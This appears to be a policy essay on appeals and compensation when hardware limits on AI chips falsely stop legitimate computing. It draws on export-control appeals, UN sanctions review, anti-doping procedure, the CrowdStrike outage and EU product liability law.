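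Judge Will, concurring in the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, called the formula "intellectually diverting" but preferred the traditional tests. He noted complaints that it left judges with almost none of their usual discretion. Posner had written that the formula was not a new legal standard and that judges usually can't put numbers on its terms. A chip panel could use it as a worksheet, since writing down even rough estimates would let a later reviewer see why the panel restored the chips.

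### When a mistake could be catastrophic

The formula is much less helpful for a large training run. Suppose a limit stops a company's run on 10,000 chips, and the panel estimates an 80% chance that the run is allowed. A final decision will take 30 days, and each day of delay costs the company $1 million that it can't recover. The expected harm of keeping the chips off is 0.8 × $30 million, or $24 million.

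The panel also has to estimate the chance that a forbidden run would cause a catastrophe during the appeal. The table is based on the assumption that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm.

| Chance of catastrophe if the run is forbidden | Harm *C* | Expected harm of restoring the chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $2 billion | Keep them off |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $20 million | Restore them |
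| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $2 million | Restore them |

The result changes at about 1 in 83,000. The panel cannot determine by experiment whether a new training run falls above or below that figure, so whoever chooses the number effectively decides the case.

*The Black Hole Case* (2009) examines lawsuits that tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because the plaintiffs feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. An injunction would have idled thousands of workers and delayed important discoveries, but the feared harm was so large that even a very small chance of it would weigh heavily. A judge who might have only ten days before the hearing couldn't check the physics, and nobody could test the question by experiment without running the risk. Outside experts would be little help, because the judge would hear from some on each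 side and all of them had a personal stake in the answer.

If the panel treats extinction as infinitely bad, the formula gives the same answer in every case. Any chance of extinction above zero would keep the training run off, and the hospital's 64 chips too, because nobody can prove that those chips could never contribute to a catastrophe.

American courts have sometimes refused to weigh the odds of a fatal accident. *The Black Hole Case* describes a 1946 dispute in Kentucky, where a railway wanted to stop a coal company from removing the underground pillars that supported a mountainside. A lower court had refused an injunction, partly because a landslide was unlikely to hit a train. The appeals court reversed this and wrote that it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". This principle would favour stopping a potentially catastrophic training run. It doesn't clearly favour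 either side in the hospital's case, because keeping the chips off could also lead to deaths.

Legislators could reduce the problem by setting a size limit before any dispute arises. The panel would apply the formula to systems below the limit. A disputed run above it would stay paused, but the company could save its progress and use the chips for other permitted work if the mechanism could separate that work from the disputed run. This would reduce the harm from a wrongful pause without requiring the panel to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The company would still lose time, so the panel should hear its case first.

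### Three appeal systems already in use

Three existing systems handle disputes in which an authority acts before the other side has had a full hearing:

| | US export controls | UN terrorism sanctions | Anti-doping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the case | A senior official of the agency that acted | An ombudsperson, then a committee of states | A laboratory, then a hearing panel |
| Time to a decision | No fixed limit | About six months of inquiry, plus the committee's time | Often weeks for the second sample; longer for a hearing |
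| Restriction during the review | Continues unless the official suspends it | Continues | Usually continues until the second sample clears the athlete |

The US export control rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, as they stood in August 2026, let anyone "directly and adversely affected" by most of the bureau's administrative actions appeal to the Under Secretary who heads it. A panel reviewing chip disputes could borrow this wording, which would probably cover a hospital that rented its chips as well as one that owned them. The bureau's *Export Administration Regulations* (2008) gave people 45 days to appeal, required a full written statement and let them request an informal hearing.

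The deadlines apply mainly to the person appealing. An older version of the rule, *Appeal from an administrative action* in the Code of Federal Regulations, required the Under Secretary to give a written decision with reasons, but only "within a reasonable time". The decision was final, and the bureau's action remained in force unless the Under Secretary suspended it. These rules would suit a dispute over a shipment that could wait in a warehouse, but they could leave the hospital's chips off indefinitely while the agency that stopped them reviewed its own decision.

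The bureau also has special procedures for protecting national security information if a case reaches court. A chip panel would need similar procedures, because revealing exactly how the detector worked would help people evade it.

Companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, use a separate procedure, in which they write to a committee of officials from several government departments. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. If four departments each had a 90% chance of recognising a mistake, and they judged independently, the committee would correct it about 66% of the time. Sandvine, a network technology company, joined the list in February 2024 and left it that October after reforming its business. But its removal was a reward for changing its conduct, which a hospital whose chips stopped by mistake would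 have no need to do.

People and organisations on the UN sanctions list for Islamic State and Al-Qaida can apply for removal to an ombudsperson who is independent of the committee that listed them. The ombudsperson normally spends four months gathering information and two months in dialogue with the applicant and others, then recommends whether to remove the name. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the listing ends after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep it or one member refers the case to the Security Council.

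A chip authority could use the same default over a much shorter period. If the technical reviewers recommended restoring the hospital's chips, the chips would restart after, say, 12 hours unless the authority's governing board unanimously objected. An official could then no longer keep the chips off by doing nothing. The default would have to include a signed licence.

By 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71, about 70% (UN Security Council, 2024). That doesn't mean 70% of the original listings were wrong, because people with weak cases may not apply and some applicants may have cut their ties with a terrorist group since being listed. A chip panel's success rate would be an equally poor measure of how often the limits made mistakes.

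The figures show that a review with real independence can overturn decisions in a politically sensitive field, even though states keep the final say. In June 2025, the committee removed another name after considering the ombudsperson's report, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025). But the whole system has handled about as many cases since 2010 as the better detector above would wrongly flag in ten days, so a chip panel couldn't spend six months on each.

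Anti-doping authorities collect the evidence for an appeal when they take the original sample. An athlete's urine sample goes into two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in the A sample, the athlete can ask it to test the B sample and can attend or send a representative. For many substances, the athlete is suspended in the meantime, but the suspension ends if the second test doesn't confirm the first.

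A suspension can do lasting harm even if it is later lifted. The Kenyan runner Bernard Lagat missed the 2003 World Championships after his A sample tested positive for the hormone EPO. His B sample cleared him only after the championships were over. Similarly, a hospital could win its appeal and restart its chips after a patient's diagnosis had already been delayed.

Whenever a limit took effect, the chip could save the sensor readings from the preceding minutes and encrypt one copy so that only the review panel could open it, like the sealed B sample in an athlete's drug test. Neither the hospital nor the authority could then alter the evidence. The readings might reveal something about the work, but much less than the scans would.

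Athletes are also responsible for any banned substance in their bodies, whatever their intentions. A similar rule would be reasonable for a cap on total operations, because an owner can see it approaching, but unfair for a limit triggered by a classifier, because the hospital can't know in advance which of its programs will look like training. Anti-doping authorities have to prove a violation to a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". A chip panel might use the same standard before ordering a permanent stop.

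In anti-doping, testing an athlete's second sample is a good way to detect contamination or a laboratory error, because those are unlikely to affect both bottles. It is much less useful if the test itself confuses an allowed substance with a banned one, since the laboratory normally uses the same method again. Many false flags on AI chips would come from a similar confusion between allowed and banned computing, so the panel should test the second copy of the readings with a different method.

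## What does a false trigger cost, and who should pay?

A review panel can order the hospital's chips back on, but by then they have stood idle and some patients have waited longer for a diagnosis. Unless a rule makes somebody else pay, the hospital and its patients bear that loss.

Nobody has measured the cost of a false trigger, because no chip limit has yet stopped real work. The dollar figures for chips below are calculated from assumed prices. Most of the evidence on real losses comes from a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024. The update crashed 8.5 million computers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026).

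### What a stop costs the owner

Suppose a false trigger stops 1,024 chips for six hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the idle time costs:

1,024 × 6 × $3 = $18,432

The cost is proportional to the price, so an owner can substitute its own price. A company that bought its chips can estimate an hourly cost by dividing what it paid by the hours it expects to use them.

A long job also loses the work done since it last saved its state. If the last save was two hours before the stop, the owner has to repeat 2,048 chip-hours of work, which adds $6,144 and brings the total to $24,576. A warning before the stop would avoid most of this extra cost.

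The loss can be just as large when only one chip stops. Chips that train a large model together usually exchange results after every step, so if one stops, the other 1,023 have to wait. Six hours of one chip's time is worth $18, but the owner loses the full $18,432 unless a spare can replace the stopped chip.

Large jobs also suffer more interruptions. If each chip had one false trigger a year, at independent times, a job on 1,024 chips would stop about every 8.6 hours, and a job on 10,000 chips about every 53 minutes. The owner can save more often to limit the damage, but saving takes time too. If each save takes *s* minutes, the job saves every *T* minutes and an interruption comes every *M* minutes on average, then:

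share of time lost ≈ *s*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the time spent repeating lost work. Their sum is smallest when *T* = √(2*sM*). If each save takes two minutes, the smaller job should save every 45 minutes and would lose about 9% of its time. The larger job should save every 14 or 15 minutes and would still lose about 28%, not counting restart time.

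Some losses depend little on the price of chips. A weather service that starts a new forecast every six hours would lose a whole forecast in a six-hour stop. A university group running a month-long simulation might lose only time, unless the results were due that week.

A fair claim should subtract any money the stop saved. Delta Air Lines put its lost revenue and extra costs from the CrowdStrike outage at $550 million but saved $50 million on fuel from cancelled flights, the technology site Gizmodo reported, so its net loss was about $500 million. A data centre with stopped chips would also save on electricity.

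### The expected loss over a year

For each cause of false triggers, an owner can estimate:

expected yearly loss = triggers per year × (idle time + repeated work + missed deadlines + damaged hardware + harm to others − savings)

The table adds up the cost of false triggers from each cause for an owner of 1,024 chips. It uses invented rates and a chip price of $30,000, and it excludes costs from missed deadlines or harm to others.

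| Cause | Times a year | Cost each time | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late licence stops every chip for six hours, and the job repeats two hours of work | 2 | $24,576 | $49,152 |
| One chip stops, a spare replaces it after half an hour, and the job repeats one hour of work | 20 | $4,608 | $92,160 |
| A false tamper alarm destroys one chip and interrupts the job in the same way | 0.5 | $34,608 | $17,304 |
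| A fault at the authority stops every chip for five days | 0.02 | $368,640 | $7,373 |

The total cost is about $166,000, or 0.6% of the $27 million it would cost to use the chips for a year at $3 per chip-hour. More than half comes from short interruptions. At these rates, the owner would gain more from reliable chips and quick replacement than from protection against a five-day outage.

For the hospital, six idle hours on its 64 chips would cost only $1,152 in chip time. In the earlier appeal example, the panel estimated that ten days of delayed diagnoses would do $500,000 of harm to patients. If that harm built up steadily, six hours would account for $12,500. A rule that compensated owners only for chip time would therefore leave out more than 90% of the loss.

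### What the 2024 outage did to hospitals

The CrowdStrike outage is the best-documented example of one technical mistake disrupting many hospitals at once. Affected computers crashed and restarted, and staff had to repair each one by hand because they couldn't install the fix over the internet.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) could measure the effects because they were already scanning hospitals for signs of ransomware attacks. From two weeks before the outage to two weeks after it, they studied US hospitals that used Epic, an electronic patient records system. Every three hours, they checked how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded, and they counted a disruption when the number differed from its recent average by at least two standard deviations. They also regularly tested the online interfaces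 through which other software requests patient records.

They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Address scans alone found 460 of these, interface tests alone found 206, and both methods found 93. About six interface tests found a failure on an ordinary day before the outage, compared with 128 on the day of the outage, so most of those 128 failures are unlikely to be coincidental.

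Four researchers then tried to work out what 1,098 of the disrupted services did. They classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Another 169 (15%) helped run the hospitals, such as staff scheduling systems, and 58 (5%) supported research. The rest were irrelevant to care, or the researchers couldn't identify them. Most hospital services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

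These counts don't show how many patients came to harm. Tully and colleagues could check only from outside whether a service responded, so a hospital might have kept using a system internally that looked down to the scans, or lost one that the scans couldn't detect. They had no confirmation from hospital staff, and they didn't measure delayed treatment, injuries or costs. The results also may not apply to hospitals that use different record software, or run services in the cloud or behind firewalls, where the scans are less likely to detect a failure.

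The study measured a software failure on ordinary computers, not a chip limit. Losing the system that displays scans is also worse than losing software that helps interpret them, because a radiologist can read a scan without that help. The recovery times may be more relevant to chips. The same faulty update disrupted some services for a few hours and others for days, so a fixed payment for each false trigger would be far too large for some hospitals and far too small for others.

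### Who could avoid the error most cheaply?

A common idea in the economics of law is that whoever could have avoided a loss most cheaply should pay for it. That party then has a reason to prevent the next one, and society doesn't spend more on prevention than it has to.

The best way to prevent a false trigger can depend on how many chips the owner has. Suppose a broken cable delays a licence by three days. The owner could have prevented the stop by buying a second connection, or the authority could have prevented it by issuing licences that lasted three days longer. For the hospital's 64 chips, the longer licences would allow about 6.6 × 10²¹ extra operations, or 0.07% of the EU AI Act's threshold. That risk is small, and accepting it is probably better than making every hospital buy a second connection. For a company with 10,000 chips, the extra three days would allow about 10% of the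 threshold, so the company should buy the connection. The authority should therefore pay for the hospital's stop but not for the company's.

Each possible payer would respond to the cost differently:

| Who pays | What the rule encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Frequent saves, spare chips, backup power and early renewals | The authority and manufacturer have less reason to prevent errors |
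| Manufacturer | Reliable meters and sensors | It may make the limit too weak |
| Authority | Reliable servers, accurate records and careful alarm settings | It may hesitate to stop dangerous work |
| Cloud provider's customers | Saving work often and choosing reliable providers | They can't repair the chips or correct the authority's records |
| Insurer | Good preparation, if careful owners pay lower premiums | One fault can affect every policyholder at once |
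| Common fund | Continued use of the chips, because owners expect payment even when nobody is at fault | Nobody has much reason to be careful unless contributions reflect the risk |

The manufacturer is the obvious party to pay for a faulty meter, because the owner can't open the chip to repair it. But the manufacturer could also save money by making its tamper sensors less sensitive, since a sensor that never goes off never leads to a claim. Petrie points out that manufacturers already want to keep costs down and avoid disrupting their customers, and recommends that independent auditors and researchers review the design. If manufacturers have to pay for false alarms, they should also face penalties when a sensor misses a real attack.

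For location checks, the cheapest solution may be to add servers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. Adding 100 servers would save money if it prevented more than about 136 stops a year like the one that cost $18,432. The network's operator has much more reason to make this comparison if it also has to pay for the stops.

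A cloud provider could refund customers only their rent, or nothing, and leave them to bear the cost of the lost work. Customers can save their work more often, but they don't know how many spare chips the provider has or how often its chips fail their checks. Requiring the provider to pay for part of the lost work would give it a reason to keep spares. The provider could then recover the money from the manufacturer or the authority if one of them caused the stop.

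Sometimes one party can prevent a failure and another can limit the damage. Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on even one computer. CrowdStrike blames Delta's slow recovery on the airline's old computer systems. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, while United Airlines cancelled only about 1,500, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. That difference doesn't prove that Delta's old systems were to blame, because the two airlines may have depended on the affected computers in different ways.

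For chips, the party that caused the stop could pay only for the loss that a reasonably prepared owner would have suffered, which would give both sides a reason to be careful. If a prepared owner would have recovered in six hours but the actual owner took 24, the actual owner would be compensated for six.

### Should the authority pay for its mistakes?

An authority that never pays for false triggers is likely to make its alarms too sensitive. The earlier rule for choosing an alarm threshold compares the harm a stop might prevent with the harm of a false stop. If the owner bears all the harm of a false stop, an authority that looks only at its own costs will ignore that harm. Politicians and newspapers may also blame the authority's officials for missing a dangerous training run, but few people will hear about a simulation the officials stopped by mistake.

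In the earlier example with 10,000 jobs a day, lowering the alarm threshold produced about 1,000 extra false flags for each extra forbidden job it caught. If every flag stopped 1,024 chips for six hours, catching that one job would cost owners about $18.4 million. That might be worth the money if the job was really dangerous, but an authority that didn't have to pay would have little reason to consider whether it was.

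Paying for every mistake could make the authority too reluctant to stop runs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company's training run on 10,000 chips is forbidden, and a forbidden run would do $100 million of harm. A ten-day stop would cost the company $7.2 million in idle time. Stopping the run would prevent an expected $10 million of harm and cause an expected $6.5 million of loss to legitimate computing (90% of $7.2 million), so the authority should stop it. But the authority would pay that expected $6.5 million from its own budget and receive nothing for the harm it prevented.

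Paying owners from general taxation would avoid this problem, but it might have no effect on officials. As a compromise, the authority could receive a separate compensation budget each year, based on the number of false stops that a well-run system should cause. At one false stop a day, costing $18,432 each, the budget would be about $6.7 million. Unspent money would return to the treasury, so the authority couldn't fund its other services by being too reluctant to stop chips. If the budget ran out, the treasury would still pay the owners, but the authority would have to explain its alarm settings to an outside auditor.

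This would not work well for a rare stop that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, since one such case could exhaust the budget for decades. The treasury could cover those losses directly, after a review of whether the officials followed their own procedures.

### Insurance and a common fund

An insurer can pay an owner before anybody has decided who was at fault, and a good insurer might refuse to cover a data centre that has no backup power. But insurance doesn't always prevent a long dispute. United Airlines had cyber insurance from several companies when the CrowdStrike outage occurred. Seven paid their shares, but Homesite refused to pay its $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

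Homesite, a cyber insurer, argues that paying United's claim over the CrowdStrike outage would let the airline recover the same loss twice (Romero, 2026, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*). It says third parties have already compensated United in full (Law360, *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*). The two companies were still in court in July 2026, two years after the outage. Rules for chip limits could prevent some disputes like this one by stating in advance who pays first and how an owner must account for compensation from other sources.

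Insurance can also protect the company that made the mistake. In its financial report for the three months to 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said that it had offered settlements to some customers, that its insurance would cover them entirely, and that the total was immaterial. But it also recorded $18.1 million of other expenses from the outage and related matters that quarter, after allowing for insurance, so it still had a financial reason to avoid another outage.

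An insurer's biggest difficulty is that chips with the same design can fail together. Suppose 1,000 owners each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and more than 20 would be very rare. If instead a single expired certificate would stop everyone's chips, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. The average payout is $10 million in both cases, but a small insurer could survive only the first. It would probably exclude system-wide failures from its policies, leaving owners without cover when they most needed it.

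A common fund could cover those failures if a government agreed to lend it money in a bad year. A levy of 0.3 cents per chip-hour, 0.1% of the assumed $3 price, would raise about $26 million a year from the owners of one million chips, enough for roughly 1,400 stops like the one in the example. The fund could pay the hospital within days, without waiting for investigators to decide whether a sensor or a server had failed.

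The fund should then recover the money from whoever caused the stop, if investigators can identify them. Without this recovery, a manufacturer with bad sensors would pay the same levy as one with good sensors and would have no reason to improve its own. The fund would bear only losses whose cause can't be identified or couldn't have been avoided at reasonable cost. This arrangement looks better than making any one party pay for everything, because the owner gets its money quickly and who bears the final cost still depends on who made the mistake.

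### Careless owners and appeals in bad faith

Owners also need a reason to be careful. If the fund paid for all repeated work, an owner could save its jobs only once a day and let others pay for the lost hours. The fund could instead pay for at most, say, one hour of repeated work. It could also reduce the payment if the owner had ignored several renewal warnings or had no backup power for chips that lose their allowance in a power cut.

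These standards should depend on what the owner can reasonably do. It would be fair to expect a company with 10,000 chips, but not a hospital with 64, to have engineers on duty at night. The owner should also know the standards before the stop, because a fund that chose them afterwards could nearly always find something the owner had failed to do.

A filing fee could discourage careless appeals. If a technical check takes two engineers two hours each at $100 an hour, it costs $400. An authority might charge that amount and refund it if the owner wins. Small owners could pay less, since a fee that a large company would barely notice might stop a clinic from appealing.

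A fee of $400 would not deter a large owner from appealing in bad faith. A company allowed to keep 10,000 chips running during a ten-day appeal would gain computing worth $7.2 million. A refundable bond of about that size would remove the advantage. The panel should keep the bond only if it finds that the company lied or withheld evidence, because an honest owner can lose an appeal by being wrong about how a rule applies, especially when the rule is new.

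Officials can act in bad faith too. If the authority knew a flag was false and kept the chips off anyway, the panel could order it to pay more than the owner lost.

### Contracts and the Delta lawsuit

Under existing law, the hospital would probably first seek compensation for a false trigger through its contract, but it might not recover much. Security Management, a trade magazine, quoted the security expert Ilia Kolochenko as saying that most contracts with cybersecurity companies exclude or cap damages of the kind Delta wants. A customer could win "a nominal victory in court" and spend more on lawyers than it received. A chip manufacturer would have good reason to put a similar cap in its contracts, particularly if a government had made it install the hardware limit.

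Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of the case but let Delta try to prove gross negligence, a much more serious failing than ordinary carelessness (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). She also allowed a computer trespass claim based on Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to add an unauthorised back door to the airline's computers.

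No court has yet decided how to divide the loss between Delta and CrowdStrike. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike issued its report for the quarter to April 2026. CrowdStrike has filed its own suit, which blames Delta's negligence for the number of cancellations, and both cases were pending in June. Even if Delta wins, the contract may limit what it receives, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

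The passengers have had less success against CrowdStrike. A federal court dismissed their suit in June 2025 because a law deregulating the airlines blocks state-law claims related to airline services. According to a CrowdStrike press release, the court applied the law even though the passengers had sued a software company, not an airline. An appeals court upheld the decision on 20 May 2026. Many passengers did get refunds from Delta, and the US Department of Transportation closed its investigation after finding that Delta had issued them promptly.

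That law does not apply to hospitals, but patients could face a similar problem. They have no contract with the chip manufacturer or the authority, so they would probably have to claim against the hospital, which may have done nothing wrong. A fund for false triggers should therefore accept claims from patients as well as owners.

### When the US government makes the mistake

Suing the US government would be difficult. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim compensation for some careless acts by federal employees, but it excludes "discretionary" functions (broadly, decisions that involve policy judgement). The exclusion applies even if an official abused that discretion.

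Setting an alarm's sensitivity would almost certainly count as a policy judgement. A clerk who typed the wrong device ID, in breach of a clear written procedure, would have a weaker claim to protection. The government might therefore have to pay for a typing error that stopped computing at one hospital but not for a badly chosen threshold that stopped it at hundreds. This gets the incentives backwards, because the threshold is the decision an authority is most likely to get wrong if it never pays.

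Without the immunity, judges would often have to decide whether a policy was wise, and officials might avoid necessary decisions for fear of a lawsuit. Congress could keep the immunity and create a separate right to fixed payments for false triggers, so courts would not have to decide whether the threshold was reasonable.

The same Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. American proposals for chip controls mainly concern exports, so many owners affected by an American mistake would be abroad and couldn't use the Act. According to CSIS, the Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process. That would give an owner a fair procedure but not necessarily compensation.

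### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, without proof that they were careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and the directive applies to products that go on the market after that date.

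Some countries may miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a law firm's survey from about mid-2026, found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Chips already on the market will stay under the older rules unless someone substantially modifies them. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that an update could bring an older product under the new rules. This could matter for Petrie's firmware design, which manufacturers could add to chips they have already sold. An update that gives a chip a new way to stop working might well count as a substantial modification, although no court has considered the question.

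The directive protects people, not organisations, so it would cover very little of the hospital's own loss:

| Loss from a false trigger | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's injury after a delayed diagnosis | Yes, if a defect in the chip caused it |
| The hospital's idle chips and lost income | No, because the hospital is an organisation and the loss is purely economic |
| A chip that a false tamper alarm destroyed | No, because the directive excludes the defective product itself |
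| A university's lost simulation data | No, because the university used the data for professional purposes |

A patient would have some advantages over Delta. The manufacturer couldn't use a contract to limit its liability. If the technology made the defect very hard to prove, the court could presume the defect existed once the patient had shown it was likely. The hospital's mistakes wouldn't reduce what the manufacturer owed the patient, because the directive treats the hospital as a third party.

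The directive's introduction states that a product could be defective if it relies on internet access and fails to maintain safety when the connection is lost. A chip that stops a medical service because a licence didn't arrive might meet that description. The manufacturer could reply that the hospital should have had another way to read its scans, and that the chip was never meant to be a safety device.

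The manufacturer would also have a stronger defence, because a manufacturer doesn't have to pay if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. If a law required every chip to stop without a licence, the manufacturer could argue that the law required the stop. The defence would be weaker if the law required only some kind of tamper sensor and the manufacturer had chosen a bad one.

This could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue, since the manufacturer was obeying the law and the authority might be immune. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims when nobody is liable under its rules, preferably funded without public money. A scheme funded by a levy on AI chips would qualify, but each country would have to create its own.

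### Losses that cross a border

An international limit would add to these problems. Suppose a hospital in one country uses chips from a second, and a server in a third sends them a faulty instruction on behalf of a treaty body. National courts usually can't hear claims against foreign governments for their official acts, and international organisations often have immunity too. Even if the hospital found a court that would hear the case, it would have to establish which country's law applied before the court could consider the faulty instruction.

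International conventions on nuclear accidents already set rules on who pays and which courts decide, so the EU directive excludes the accidents they cover. A treaty on chip limits would need similar rules. The rules should let an owner or patient claim directly, so that compensation doesn't depend on whether their government wants a diplomatic dispute. They should also name one body to hear the claims, set a deadline for payment and specify how the states share the cost.

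Dividing the cost equally would be simple, but it would give each state less reason to prevent its own mistakes. If ten states split every loss equally, a state that ran a faulty server would pay only a tenth of the damage. A better rule would charge the state that caused the stop and share the cost only when investigators couldn't identify the cause.

The treaty would also have to cover shutdowns caused by disagreements between states. In one flexHEG proposal, every chip locks if the states fail to approve an update in time. Locking one million chips for a day would cost their owners $72 million at the assumed price. A state that had to pay this for refusing to sign would be less likely to threaten a shutdown to win concessions. But the same rule would punish a state that refused because it had found a serious flaw in the update. The treaty could suspend the charge while independent engineers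 examined the flaw.

A state could refuse to pay, and no court could easily force it to. Each state should therefore deposit money with the fund before the limits take effect, perhaps in proportion to the number of chips on its territory. A deposit of $72 per chip, or $72 million for one million chips, would compensate the owners for one day's shutdown.
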